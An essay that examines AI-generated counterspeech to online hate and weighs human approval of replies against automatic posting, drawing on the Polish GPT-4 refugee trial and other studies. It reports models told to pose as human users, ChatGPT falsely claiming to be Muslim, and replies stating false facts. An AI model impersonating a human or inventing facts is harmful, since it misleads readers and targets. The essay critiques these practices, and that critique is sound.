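# Generated counterspeech without human review: harm to users, effects on moderators, and the case for approval before posting

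## Generated counterspeech and the points where a person can step in

Counterspeech is a direct reply to hateful content that tries to challenge or weaken it without removing it. Volunteers have written such replies by hand for years, some alone and some in organised groups. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write them within seconds for a few cents each. Much of the argument about these generated replies is over whether a person has to read them before they are posted.

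### Hate speech and the reply to it

Hate speech has no settled definition. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, defines it in *Combating Hate Speech* (2022), a recommendation to its member states, as expression that incites or justifies violence, hatred or discrimination against people, or denigrates them, because of traits such as religion, nationality, disability or sexual orientation. According to the preamble, national, European and international bodies understand the term differently. Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of AI in Counterspeech*, a report for the Bavarian research institute bidt, describe hate speech as attacks on people for their real or perceived membership of a social group, and add that no legally binding definition exists. They separate explicit hate, such as a dehumanising metaphor, from implicit hate, such as a negative stereotype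 or a sexist meme. Implicit hate is more common, and people agree about it less. Software that looks for hate speech still needs a single definition, and in practice it uses that of whoever labelled its training examples.

Definitions of counterspeech vary too. Buerger (2024), in *Counterspeech*, a literature review for the Dangerous Speech Project, defines it as a direct response that refutes or undermines hateful or dangerous speech. The Future of Free Speech's *A toolkit on using counterspeech to tackle online hate speech* also gives a wider definition from the civil liberties advocate Nadine Strossen, who includes general education against hateful ideas, and a narrower one from the Mannerheim League for Child Welfare, which counts only humane and empathetic expression. Most definitions do not require politeness. The requirement of a direct reply matters more here, because a system that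 replies to the wrong comment rebukes the person who wrote it.

Only a platform or whoever runs the page can delete a comment or ban its author, but anyone with an account can post a reply, which leaves the comment in place. American lawyers trace the preference for answering speech over silencing it to a 1927 opinion by the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give more practical reasons: moderation often removes legitimate speech, and people whose posts are deleted can move to a platform with looser rules. The Council of Europe gives replies a more limited role. It reserves criminal law for the gravest expressions and civil or administrative law for a middle category, and it lists counterspeech among the responses to offensive expression that is too mild to restrict.

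When a comment is answered instead of deleted, its target can still read it, and the new activity underneath may bring it more readers. A mistaken reply also leaves a public rebuke under the comment, whereas often only the author notices when a comment is wrongly deleted.

### Three audiences

A reply to a hateful comment has three audiences: the poster, who wrote the comment; the target, the person or group the comment attacks; and bystanders, everyone else who reads the exchange. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 90 papers and found that counterspeech has a distinct purpose for each audience.

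A reply succeeds with the poster if he deletes the comment, stops writing others like it or changes his mind. Changing his mind seems to be hard, but it happens. The Future of Free Speech recounts the case of Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church and spread its hatred of gay people on Twitter until patient strangers there led her to doubt the church and eventually leave it. For the target, success means feeling less alone and less threatened, and knowing that many people do not share the poster's view. This can happen without any visible change in the thread, so likes and deletions do not measure it.

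Many counterspeakers say they write mainly for bystanders. Some hope to reach the "movable middle", readers without firm views who might otherwise come to share the poster's. Others write for people who already agree with them but do not dare to say so. Counterspeech succeeds with these readers when they do not adopt the hateful claim, stop mistaking a few loud comments for general opinion, or join in the counterspeech.

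The same reply can work well for one audience and badly for another. A sarcastic line may delight bystanders but make the poster more stubborn, and a gentle appeal to the poster's frustrations may seem to the person attacked like sympathy for the wrong person. Anyone who approves or rejects a draft therefore has to know whom it is for.

### Why automation attracts people

Hate speech is a small share of most online discussion, but there is so much discussion that many people see it. Obermaier and colleagues cite a representative German survey in which 45% of people aged 16 and over had come across hatred online, and 69% of those aged 16 to 24. In another German study they cite, only 25% of those who saw hate speech intervened.

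Mun, Buerger and colleagues (2024), in *Counterspeakers' Perspectives*, tried to find out why. They interviewed ten experienced counterspeakers and surveyed 342 ordinary social media users, nearly all of them American. In the survey, 22% said they encountered hate speech frequently or constantly, and 8% said they responded to it that often. One counterspeaker spent up to two hours looking for a thread worth entering, and another said that composing a sensible reply took "forever". They also received abuse for replying. Chung and colleagues add that effective replies take expertise, and that long exposure to hateful material wears counterspeakers down.

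Of the survey's 330 respondents who had seen hate speech online, 22% had kept quiet because they did not know what to say and 21% because they lacked time. A language model removes both obstacles. Another 31% feared angry or threatening messages, which a bot account would receive in their place. But 73% had thought that a reply would make no difference, and generating more replies does not address that doubt. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) paid just under five cents for each reply their model wrote. A slim chance of doing good may justify that expense, even if it would not justify spending an evening writing replies. Experiments are needed to find out whether generated replies do good.

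Researchers have run into the same bottleneck. In *Counter with Evidence!* (2026), annotators labelled hateful comments by hand, recording the type of hate, the group under attack and the evidence against the claim. Writing thousands of replies the same way was too slow, so Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote them and the annotators read a random sample.

### One comment, step by step

In an invented example, a regional newspaper shares a story on its public page about long waits at the town's medical practice. A reader comments, "No wonder you can't get an appointment since they put the refugees in the old school. They take everything and give nothing back." The comment contains no slur or threat. The reader mostly complains about a service and guesses at the cause in the first sentence, then judges a whole group in the second.

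For just under four weeks in August and September 2023, Podolak and colleagues ran a system that looked for hostile posts about Ukrainian refugees on Polish X (formerly Twitter) and replied to some of them.

The first step is to collect posts. Their program searched for a list of Polish words and hashtags, from slurs to ordinary words such as "Ukrainian" and "privileges", and found 61,507 posts. It ran four times a day and took only posts less than four hours old, because a reply that arrives after most readers have left reaches hardly anyone. A search for "refugees" would find the comment about the old school but miss the same thought phrased as a joke about "our new guests". People already choose the search terms, and they can also do the searching themselves. In the volunteer network #iamhere, members look for hateful comments under news stories and pass them to administrators, who pick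 a few for the whole group to answer.

Next, a classifier, which is a program trained on labelled examples, sorts the text as hateful or not. Podolak and colleagues trained theirs on 632 posts, 211 of them hateful. The project had four labellers, all white Polish men in their early twenties, and when the team enlarged the collection, one person labelled each post. Four other people might have labelled some posts differently, and the invented comment is a borderline case. A classifier that gives weight to "they take everything" will flag it, but one trained on many complaints about waiting times may not.

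A false positive is a comment that the classifier wrongly flags as hateful, such as an ordinary complaint, and its author would receive an undeserved reply. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are hateful. A system can achieve high precision by flagging only the blatant cases, but this leaves many hateful comments unanswered. Although Podolak and colleagues aimed for the highest precision they could get, false positives were still the most common reason their reviewers gave for rejecting a draft. Some of these errors occurred because the training examples contained nothing about the grain dispute between Poland and Ukraine, and the classifier mistook complaints about it for hatred of refugees.

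A person can first confirm that the comment is hateful, before anyone considers a reply. This judgement is separate from approving a reply, and the Polish trial shows that reviewers can make it when there is no reply to approve. They checked the classification of every flagged post in the comparison group, where no replies were written.

Once a person, or the classifier alone, selects the comment for an answer, a person or the software must choose a strategy. Researchers have sorted strategies in many ways. Chung and colleagues start from eight types that earlier researchers identified on Twitter, including facts, humour, denunciation and pointing out hypocrisy. Obermaier and colleagues use five families: empathy, reason, norms, sanctions and support for the target. Wang and colleagues combine three either-or choices (question or statement, friendly or critical tone, appeal to reason or to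 feeling), which also makes eight. Four common strategies might produce the following answers to the comment about the old school.

| Strategy | Possible reply | Audience it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | "Two of the practice's five doctors left in spring, before anyone moved into the school. The notice is on its website." | Bystanders |
| Empathy | "Weeks of waiting for a doctor would make anyone angry. The families in the school are stuck in the same queue." | Poster, and to some extent the target |
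| Warning of consequences | "This page takes down comments that attack whole groups, and yours is close to that." | Poster |
| Humour | "They brought us a goalkeeper, which is more than the council has managed in ten years." | Bystanders |

Each can go wrong. The factual reply is useless if the doctors left in autumn. The warning is safe if it refers to the page's own rules, but a model that threatened the poster with the police over a lawful comment would be making a false legal claim. A person can set the strategy once for all comments of a type, choose it case by case, or leave it to the model. *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025) tests the last two options. In one condition the model receives only the comment, and in the other it also receives a named strategy to follow.

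Generation takes seconds. The model works from a prompt, a set of written instructions with supporting material. In the Polish system, the prompt contained some background on the war, two example exchanges to imitate, a limit of 200 characters, and the three most relevant articles from a collection of 23 that the team had vetted. Adding retrieved articles to the prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it is meant to make the model draw on checked sources as well as its training. If the collection has nothing on the medical practice, the model may still make up a plausible number of doctors. The team also told the model in the prompt that it was a young Polish Twitter user and not a language model, although the account's public profile clearly identified it as a bot.

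In co-writing, a person writes the reply and decides whether to post it, while the model only makes suggestions. The Future of Free Speech has described a similar approach, an app that would draft a reply in the user's own voice from samples of their writing and leave the rest to them.

Once a draft is written, software can reject it if it is too long, contains a listed insult or links to a page outside the vetted collection. Meaning is harder to screen. One draft in the Polish trial defended Ukrainians by calling them "our workforce", which the reviewers thought could offend even though it contains no forbidden word. Other drafts linked to a vetted article that did not support their claims.

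Under automatic posting, the system publishes the reply without anyone having read it. Under review before posting, a person reads it first and can approve, edit or reject it. Obermaier and colleagues' advice to keep AI in support of human judgement would favour review. Editing can fix a draft with one bad detail, such as the wrong month for the doctors' departure, but it takes longer than approving or rejecting. Podolak and colleagues gave the reviewer 45 minutes to approve or reject each draft, without editing, and turned down 406 of 1,282. Their paper describes the rule once as approval by the reviewer and once as posting whatever the reviewer had not blocked. The difference may not have mattered in the trial, since the team reports that it checked every reply. It would matter a great deal in a busier system, where a reply still unread after 45 minutes would be dropped under the first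 rule and published under the second.

After the reply is posted, the reader on the newspaper's page may well write back, "So I'm a racist for wanting a doctor?" The bot can stay silent, which looks evasive, or answer, which means repeating generation, checks and approval with a more irritated poster. A person who only monitors at this stage can delete a bad reply, apologise, take over the conversation or switch off the account, but only after some people have read the reply. Podolak and colleagues first counted likes, views and answers about 15 minutes after posting and followed the figures until six days after the last intervention.

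Mun and colleagues interviewed activists who already do counterspeech. Some wanted software to find hate speech for them, but wanted full control of every step after that. The ordinary users in the survey were more willing to hand over the later steps too, especially the last one, where the abuse arrives.

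## Three views on who should approve a generated reply

Researchers disagree about how much to leave to software, as did the activists and ordinary users whom Mun and colleagues studied. Some want a person to approve every generated reply, some would let software post by itself, and others want people to write the replies with models only helping. Few argue their position at length. Most state it in the ethics statement at the end of a technical paper or in a list of recommendations, and one recent defender of automatic posting made his case on TikTok. Testing each view fairly therefore requires filling in the steps its holders leave out.

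### Approval of every reply

In *DisCGen*, Hassan and Alikhani (2023) had GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, write counterspeech that made a specified conversational move, such as correcting a claim or asking a probing question. Some of the replies in their tests agreed with the hateful comment. They warn that an insensitive reply can hurt social media users' feelings instead of making the platform safer. They therefore argue that generation should take psychological pressure off moderators and users without replacing them, and that nobody should use it indiscriminately across social media. "In an ideal case", they write, a person would review each reply before posting.

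They give this only a few sentences. With the gaps filled, the argument for approval runs:

1. An inappropriate reply can hurt the people who read it, including those it is meant to defend.
2. Language models write some inappropriate replies.
3. No filter or rule can reliably pick out those drafts beforehand.
4. A person who reads a draft can usually recognise a bad one and stop it before anyone else sees it.
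5. Reading a draft costs a person much less than writing a reply.
6. So a person should approve every generated reply before posting.

Hassan and Alikhani support the first two premises and the conclusion, though they present approval as an ideal, which is weaker than a rule. They do not discuss the third premise, on which the claim that every draft needs approval depends. If software could separate the risky drafts from the safe ones, a person would need to read only the risky ones. The Polish draft about "our workforce", which no list of forbidden words would have caught, suggests that software cannot yet do this well. The fifth premise matters because Hassan and Alikhani want generation to relieve moderators. If reading drafts is nearly as hard as writing replies, requiring moderators to read every draft removes that relief.

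Saha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) oppose automatic posting more firmly in *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs*. They had GPT-2, DialoGPT, FlanT5 and ChatGPT answer hateful comments without training them for the task. In their ethics statement, they call such models very unreliable, recall chatbots that turned hateful when companies released them without supervision, and oppose "fully automatic pipelines for countering hate speech".

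They base this position on the state of the technology, but their own figures already weaken it. A classifier trained to recognise counterspeech gave ChatGPT's replies average scores of 0.85 to 0.95 out of 1 on four collections of hateful comments, while no other model scored above 0.56. Models have improved a great deal since then, and incoherence is no longer a good reason to read every draft. Insensitivity is a better reason, because it depends more on the situation than on the prose. A model that writes well can still joke about goalkeepers to a man whose mother has waited two months for a diagnosis.

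Saha and colleagues also call for the "active participation" of counterspeakers, but do not say whether that means approving drafts or writing replies.

Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) treat human review as one safeguard among several in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*. They gave a model the surrounding conversation and the poster's earlier comments so that it could tailor its reply. They write that anyone who deploys such a system should also be open about the use of AI, limit the profiling of users, audit the output for bias and manipulation, and let users and communities contest the replies or opt out of them. They do not specify that the review must come before posting.

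Approval of every reply may be necessary, but it cannot be the only safeguard. The reviewer sees one comment and one draft at a time. If the system writes gentle replies to one community's posters and harsh replies to another's, the reviewer may find each reply acceptable, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares a few hundred of them. The reviewer also cannot undo the profiling, because the software goes through the poster's history before it writes the draft.

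### Automatic posting

The researchers who supply the best reasons for automatic posting mostly decline to recommend it. Cima and colleagues write that the sheer scale of toxic content makes manual replies unfeasible, and that writing them exposes people to hostility and retaliation. In Obermaier and colleagues' words, human counterspeakers "simply cannot keep pace". Together with some points about timing and silence, these reasons make a serious argument:

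1. Hateful comments appear faster than people can answer them or approve answers to them.
2. A reply does most of its good while people are still reading the thread.
3. Reviewers have to read the abuse along with the drafts, and long exposure harms them.
4. Silence does harm too, because the target faces the comment alone and bystanders may take it for general opinion.
5. The occasional bad reply does less harm than the silence and delay that review would cause.
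6. So software should post replies without waiting for a person.

The premise that there are too many drafts for people to review holds for large platforms but not for many smaller ones. Podolak and colleagues' system produced about fifty drafts a day, which one person can read. A platform that drafted 10,000 replies a day would need about 83 hours of reading every day, even at thirty seconds a draft.

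People who work with targets agree that timing matters. In *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 computer science studies of counterspeech and held focus groups with five British charities that deal with online gender-based violence. The charities wanted to know the date of a post before deciding how to respond, because answering old abuse can bring it new readers. This is as much a reason to avoid late replies as to reply quickly. A system with review can avoid late replies by discarding any draft that nobody has approved in time.

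Dinkar and colleagues also come closer than most researchers to accepting replies that nobody has read. They suggest that responding to a dogpile, where many accounts attack one person at once, may require generation at scale and "quantity over quality". Visible support matters more there than polished sentences. But a reader who sees twenty supportive replies normally assumes that twenty people care. If one program wrote them all, the number means little to a reader who knows this, and the operator has misled any reader who doesn't. The focus group at one of the charities, the Compass Centre, was made up of young activists who had survived gender-based violence, and they agreed unanimously that operators should make clear when a reply is artificial.

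Obermaier and colleagues cite research showing that labeling hate speech to train classifiers can severely harm the well-being of the people who do it. Automatic posting spares reviewers from exposure to hate speech, but people still have to label the training examples and handle complaints.

Leaving hateful content unanswered also does harm. *Threat and Remedy* (Rieger and Haim, 2026) cites evidence that exposure to such content makes people less willing to take part in public discussion online, and notes that minorities, women, activists and journalists receive a disproportionate share of it. But a generated reply is valuable here only if it undoes some of that harm.

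Even if it does, the argument still depends on the claim that silence and delay do more harm than the occasional bad reply. None of these researchers compares the two. The harms also fall on different people. Silence harms the target, who is left alone with the comment, while a bad reply may harm a man who complained about a waiting list and is publicly called a bigot for it. Helping a hundred targets does not obviously entitle a platform to do that to him.

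People who build bots have been less hesitant than people who write ethics statements. In 2021, Bilewicz and colleagues published a trial of a bot that answered personal attacks on Reddit. In October 2026, Marcus Hutchins, a British security expert who helped stop the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, revealed a bot of his own. "Trolls tend to spray and prey," he said in a video explaining his reasons, quoted in Tech Times UK's *WannaCry Hero Builds AI Bot to Trap Internet Trolls in Endless Arguments* (2026). Hutchins thinks the usual advice to people facing online harassment, to block the troll and move on, leaves the troll free to find someone who takes the abuse harder.

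When a mean comment appeared under one of his posts, Hutchins looked through the commenter's history. If the person seemed to be a serial harasser, he added the account to a watchlist, and his program passed its later replies to a language model, which answered them automatically. His prompt told the model that it was a "calm, confident human being" and that its job was to be "as annoying as possible" while keeping the troll engaged. He tested the system for three days. According to Tech Times UK, one user argued with it for about 20 minutes a day, and the account went private after Hutchins revealed what had been happening.

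Hutchins uses his own judgement only to choose whom to answer, and leaves the wording entirely to the model. That makes sense because he aims to occupy the troll rather than persuade him. Almost any reply will do as long as the troll responds, and one that infuriates him is a success.

This reasoning does not carry over to a newspaper's page, where a bystander may believe a false figure and a target may read a careless insult. An endless quarrel also keeps the troll's comments active and visible to everyone else. Three days under one man's posts cannot show that the trolls bothered fewer people. The troll may have spent 20 minutes of his free time on the quarrel and still sent his other victims as much abuse as before.

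### People as authors

For other researchers, approval comes too late to mend what is wrong with a generated reply. Rieger and Haim want AI to serve as "partner and coach" while people do the speaking. In their view counterspeech owes its worth to authenticity and agency. A reply has authenticity if readers perceive it as genuine, personal and not automated, and agency is the speaker's sense that the reply is his own and that he is responsible for it. The argument can be put this way:

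1. A reply in support of a target matters largely because another person has chosen to object in public.
2. A language model makes no such choice and has nothing to lose by objecting, so its solidarity is hollow.
3. Approving a draft certifies that it is fit to post, but does not make the words the reviewer's own.
4. So even an approved reply lacks what matters most in solidarity.
5. Models can still help a person to find hateful comments, check facts and phrase an answer.
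6. So people should write the replies and decide to post them, and models should only help.

Some of the replies in Saha and colleagues' experiments illustrate the second premise. One strategy they tested was affiliation, where the speaker appeals to a group he belongs to, and they prompted it with openings such as "I also belong" and "I am a christian". In another example, ChatGPT answered a comment that women should not vote by saying "I am a Muslim" and explaining what "our faith" teaches about equality. A Muslim who wrote those words would have shown readers that at least one Muslim disagreed with the comment. A reviewer could strike out ChatGPT's false claim, but that would leave a general remark about fairness.

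According to Rieger and Haim's summary, the counterspeakers whom Mun and colleagues interviewed and surveyed valued AI as a source of information, training and emotional support. But they had related worries that replies would lose their authenticity, that they themselves would lose agency, and that a model writing on their behalf would misrepresent them. These are the views of people who write replies, whereas the argument is about what a reply means to the person it defends, who might welcome a generated reply even if an experienced activist would be embarrassed to sign it.

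The charities in Dinkar and colleagues' focus groups work more closely with targets, and some of the participants had been targets themselves. They took far more account of circumstances than the software does, asking how many followers the poster had, whether he often posted such things, how widely the post had spread and how well he seemed to know the woman he was attacking. Participants from two charities favoured sarcasm or shaming for someone with a large following, and a kinder reply, such as "What if this was your sister?", for someone without one. Some charities have strict policies against engaging the poster at all.

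Little of this appears in the research on generated replies. About 43% of the work that Dinkar and colleagues reviewed does not even mention which group the hateful comment attacks. In 26 cases, the researchers themselves or other academics labelled or judged the counterspeech.

This is a strong case for giving people who know the field a say in each reply, but a weaker one for having them write it, since an expert reviewer with the same information could apply the same judgement to a draft. The Compass Centre's young activists debated whether a bot should have a male persona or none, which suggests that they had not ruled out bots. But the researchers had opened each session by explaining AI-generated counterspeech, so the participants may have assumed that a bot would be used.

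Obermaier and colleagues suggest that AI could help to formulate logical or calming replies and patiently point out contradictions, while people would continue to offer empathy, show solidarity with targets and uphold civil norms. On the newspaper's page, a model could explain when the two doctors left the practice, and a neighbour would tell the families in the old school that they are welcome. The proposal accepts the argument about hollow solidarity for supportive replies, where it is strongest. It does not apply the argument to factual corrections, where it is weakest, because a correct date is just as correct when a machine supplies it.

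The division leaves open who approves the machine's replies. Elsewhere in their report, the experts warn against fully automated or unsupervised systems and ask for a "machine-in-the-loop", a tool that supports a person's judgement without dictating what they say. Factual replies suit a machine best in principle, but in 2025 experiments that the experts cite, about one in three checkable claims by the most persuasive models was false. A plausible but wrong fact is also one of the harder errors for a hurried reviewer to spot.

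The most doubtful claim in the case for human authorship is that approving words does not make them one's own. When a mayor reads out condolences drafted by her speechwriter, the words are hers because she considered them, could have refused them and will answer for them. A reviewer who knows the thread, edits the draft and posts it under his own name is in much the same position, unlike one who clicks through four hundred drafts a day for an anonymous bot account. How far approval falls short of authorship therefore depends a good deal on the reviewer's working conditions.

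Co-writing has a milder form of the same problem. Obermaier and colleagues cite a finding that people rate text written by AI, or with its help, as less empathetic than text written by humans alone. They also warn that users may accept suggestions without thinking and without feeling that the words are theirs. However, a co-writing tool designed for counterspeech has given its users a greater sense of ownership than general chatbots do.

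The three works behind this view are also closely connected, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among three separate groups would. Buerger co-wrote Mun and colleagues' study and the experts' report, Haim co-wrote the experts' report and *Threat and Remedy*, and the two later works rely on the earlier study for their concerns about authenticity.

### Where the views part

A short calculation shows what approval and automatic posting disagree about. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are bad, *h* the harm that a bad reply does and *b* the benefit of a good one. A reviewer stops a share *c* of the bad drafts. Delay and mistaken rejections lose a share *d* of the benefit that the good drafts would have brought, and reviewing costs *r* per draft in wages and strain. Review then beats automatic posting when

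*e* × *c* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *d* × *b* + *r*

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the drawbacks of review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of drafts are bad, the reviewer stops 80% of them, and review loses a fifth of the benefit. Leaving *r* aside, review is worthwhile if a bad reply does at least 4.75 times as much harm as a good one does good. If the reviewer stops only 40% of the bad drafts, that figure rises to 9.5. If he still stops 80% but works fast enough that review loses only a twentieth of the benefit, it falls to about 1.2. People who agree that bad replies are harmful can therefore still disagree about review, because they have different expectations of how many bad drafts the reviewer will stop and how fast he will work.

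Error rates determine *e*, which has to include replies to people who wrote nothing hateful. Experiments on posters, targets and bystanders provide evidence about *b* and *h*. If those experiments find that generated replies do no good on average, the best policy is to post none, reviewed or not.

Defenders of approval take the reliability of reviewers, *c*, for granted more readily than any other figure. *c* may also depend on *e*, since a reviewer who has just approved two hundred good drafts in a row may not read the next one very closely.

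A second reviewer shortens the wait but doubles the wage bill. The burden on moderators should be included in *r*, but its size depends on what they did before. Reading drafts is a relief for moderators who used to write replies all day, but it adds work for those who only deleted comments.

Those who want people to write the replies claim that a reply does less good when readers know or suspect that a machine wrote it. This is a claim about *b*, and experiments can test it. The same people also claim that a machine should not speak up for a community, whatever effect its words have, which experiments cannot test.

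Responsibility does not fit into the calculation either. If Hutchins's bot insults somebody, Hutchins is responsible because he owns the bot and chose the target. When a platform posts automatically, the page's owner, the programmer and the company that supplied the model can each blame the others. If approval is required, a specific person has accepted the reply, but that person may be a contractor who had thirty seconds to read it and no say in how the system works. People who write their own replies are plainly responsible for them, although Obermaier and colleagues observe that tools which prompt users to speak up shift the burden from platforms to users. Rieger and Haim propose that platforms and civil society groups set public rules on who may use AI-assisted counterspeech, when and how. At a minimum, those rules would require operators to disclose AI authorship and to treat social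 groups equally.

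## How often an unreviewed system would post a bad reply

The value of review depends heavily on *e*, the share of drafts that are bad. No published trial seems to have measured how many mistakes a language model makes when it posts counterspeech unsupervised for weeks. The closest evidence is the drafts that reviewers rejected in the Polish trial, since automatic posting would have published all of them.

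A draft can be bad in five main ways. It can answer someone who wrote nothing hateful, agree with the hateful comment, state something false, insult or slight a group, or strike the wrong tone. Rewording can fix all of these except answering the wrong person.

### What the Polish reviewers rejected

Podolak and colleagues had little hate speech to train on. They read random samples of Polish posts until they had 20 hateful ones, and found 20 more among the same users' other posts. Then, in six rounds, they ran their classifier on 1,000 new posts and picked out representative examples, both hateful and harmless, until they had 632. The classifier they chose for the trial turns a post into numbers that represent its meaning and uses them to estimate how likely the post is to be hateful. On the test examples, every post it flagged was hateful (a precision of 1.00), but it missed 36% of the hateful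 posts.

In the trial, the classifier flagged 3,143 of the 61,507 posts. The program randomly assigned each flagged post to receive a reply or to stay unanswered for comparison. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, drafted 1,282 replies using the vetted articles. Four reviewers shared the checking, with 45 minutes for each draft, and rejected 406 drafts, or 31.7%.

| Kind of error | Reviewers' reason | Drafts | Share of all drafts |
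|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | The post was not hateful | 238 | 18.6% |
| Wrong tone or poor fit | On topic, but little better than spam | 91 | 7.1% |
| Wrong tone or poor fit | Off topic | 43 | 3.4% |
| False facts | False or unverified statement | 16 | 1.2% |
| False facts | The linked article did not support the reply | 15 | 1.2% |
| Bias or insult | Controversial wording | 3 | 0.2% |

More than half of the rejections happened because a classifier had flagged harmless posts, not because of GPT-4's writing. The classifier had made no false alarms in testing, but it flagged 238 harmless posts in use, nearly one in five of those that received a draft. The team appears to have taken its test and training examples from the same hand-picked collection, a third of which was hateful. A live feed contains much less hate and many more unusual cases, such as the complaints about the grain dispute.

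Of the 1,044 drafts that answered hateful posts, the reviewers rejected 168, or 16%. Most of these were useless rather than dangerous. The off-topic drafts often answered posts containing a video, picture or link that the system could not read. The false drafts are more worrying, because a bystander who knew the facts would have noticed the error and might have trusted the hateful post more. GPT-4 tended to make categorical claims, and it tried to debunk true statements that were mildly critical of Ukrainians. The team's list of reasons for rejection does not include agreeing with the hateful post, so either GPT-4 never did so or the reviewers counted such drafts under another heading.

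Without reviewers, the account would have published about 15 of these drafts a day, nine of them addressed to people who had written nothing hateful. If we again assume that a reviewer stops 80% of bad drafts and that review loses a fifth of the benefit, then with an *e* of 31.7%, review is worthwhile even if a bad reply does only slightly more than half as much harm as a good reply does good.

In the trial, 876 drafts remained after the rejections, but the bot posted only 753 replies. Podolak and colleagues do not explain the missing 123. Some users may have deleted their posts before the bot could answer, or the 45 minutes may have run out.

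The gap is larger among the flagged posts. An even random split would have put about 1,570 in each group, but only 729 remained in the comparison group, where reviewers removed only false positives. If nothing else reduced that group, more than half of the posts the classifier flagged there were harmless, compared with 19% among the posts with drafts. The classifier's precision in the trial could therefore have been anywhere from about 46% to 81%.

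### What the approved replies did

Podolak and colleagues measured how many likes and replies each hateful post gained per additional view, leaving out the bot's own replies. The table gives the difference between answered and unanswered posts.

| Hateful posts compared | Likes per view | *p*-value | Replies per view | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts, at least 10 new views | −23% | 0.027 | +158% | 0.001 |
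| Original posts, at least 100 new views | −8% | 0.28 | +28% | 0.12 |
| Replies to other posts, at least 10 new views | +8% | 0.78 | +387% | below 0.001 |
| Replies to other posts, at least 100 new views | −16% | 0.15 | +40% | 0.14 |

A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the bot's replies had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. Likes fell significantly only for original posts with at least 10 new views, from about 35 to 27 per 1,000 views (*p* = 0.027). In the other three groups, the difference could easily be due to chance. Making four comparisons also raises the chance that at least one will fall below 0.05 by luck. A common correction for this would require a *p*-value below 0.0125, and 0.027 is above that threshold. A second test gave a *p*-value of 0.003, but it treated the average for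 the answered posts as if it were exact.

Review also made the two groups less alike. Posts with bad drafts dropped out of the answered group, but similar posts stayed in the comparison group because nobody had drafted replies to them. Posts with videos and links often led to off-topic drafts, so they were probably more common in the comparison group. If such posts collect more likes per view, part of the 23% comes from this selection rather than the replies.

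Other users replied more under posts the bot had answered. Under original posts with at least 10 new views, their replies rose from about 3 to 8 per 1,000 views. The bot was the first to reply to at least 39% of these posts. Podolak and colleagues suspect that many of the additional replies came from the poster or from people already following the topic, but they did not analyse this. Replies from bystanders who join in against the poster are a success for counterspeech, unlike replies from the poster's friends mocking the bot. When the bot's reply to an original post linked to a vetted article, the increase in replies was 24% larger than without a link, but the links made no difference to likes.

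All these effects come from replies that had passed review. The team did not test its system without supervision, which it lists as a limitation of the trial.

### Replies that agree with the comment

Hassan and Alikhani counted replies that agreed with the comment they were meant to counter, an error missing from the Polish list. They had GPT-3 answer 200 comments from Reddit. When they asked it only for counterspeech, 12 replies (6%) agreed with the comment. The count was 8 (4%) when GPT-3 first had to choose a conversational move, and 4 (2%) when the researchers named the move. These counts are small, so chance may explain part of the difference. The researchers took the named moves from replies that Reddit users had written to the same comments, and a live system usually has no such reply to consult.

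Their printed example shows how hard it is to count such failures. A parent writes that school is for reading, maths and history, that a five-year-old should not learn about sexuality there, and that it is the parent's job to decide when the time is right. GPT-3's plain reply begins with "Agreed" and recommends that schools focus on the basics. Its reply when it chose its own move is almost identical. Only the reply with a named move objects, explaining that sex education helps children protect themselves from abuse.

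Hassan and Alikhani present the agreement as a critical failure, although the parent names no group and insults nobody. In a thread about picture books featuring gay parents, the comment might well be hostile, and agreeing with it would let down the families it targets. Read alone, it is an opinion about a curriculum, and "Agreed" is a civil answer. The reply that counts as a success lectures a parent who may have written nothing hateful. Part of the 6% may therefore be due to errors in labelling the comments.

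The software first used to pick out comments for the project scored 91 out of 100 in testing, on a measure that combines precision with the share of hateful comments caught. On Reddit, however, it often flagged inoffensive discussions about LGBT people and people of colour. The researchers checked the generated replies for offensive language with another classifier, which flagged 20% of them, mostly wrongly, because they dealt with sensitive topics or mentioned minorities. Used as an automatic filter, it would have discarded many good replies and made the system only slightly safer.

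### How an accurate classifier rebukes mostly innocent people

Suppose a system reads 100,000 comments, 1% of which are hateful, and replies to every comment it flags. It flags 90% of the hateful comments and 2% of the harmless ones. Because there are 99 times as many harmless comments as hateful ones, it sends 900 replies to hateful comments and 1,980 to harmless ones, a precision of 31%. If 5% of the comments are hateful, the same system sends 4,500 replies to hateful comments and 1,900 to harmless ones, a precision of 70%.

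In general, let *q* be the share of comments that are hateful, *s* the share of hateful comments that the system catches and *f* the share of harmless comments that it flags. Then

precision = (*q* × *s*) / (*q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *f*)

To reach 90% precision when 1% of comments are hateful, the system could flag only about one in every thousand harmless comments. The Polish classifier exceeded that limit, flagging roughly 1% to 3% of the harmless posts it checked, depending on how one estimates the trial's missing numbers.

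The share of hateful comments varies widely. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 240,000 tweets, sampled at random from one day in September 2022 and covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average 0.7% were hateful, from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. At 0.7%, the imaginary system's precision drops to 24%. News sites and rougher platforms have more hate. Obermaier and colleagues cite studies in which 8.6% to 10% of comments on news were uncivil and a smaller share hateful. They add that the share can reach 25% on social media and rises after events such as terror attacks. An operator can also raise the share of hate among the comments the system checks by searching for slurs, but the system will then miss hate expressed in ordinary words.

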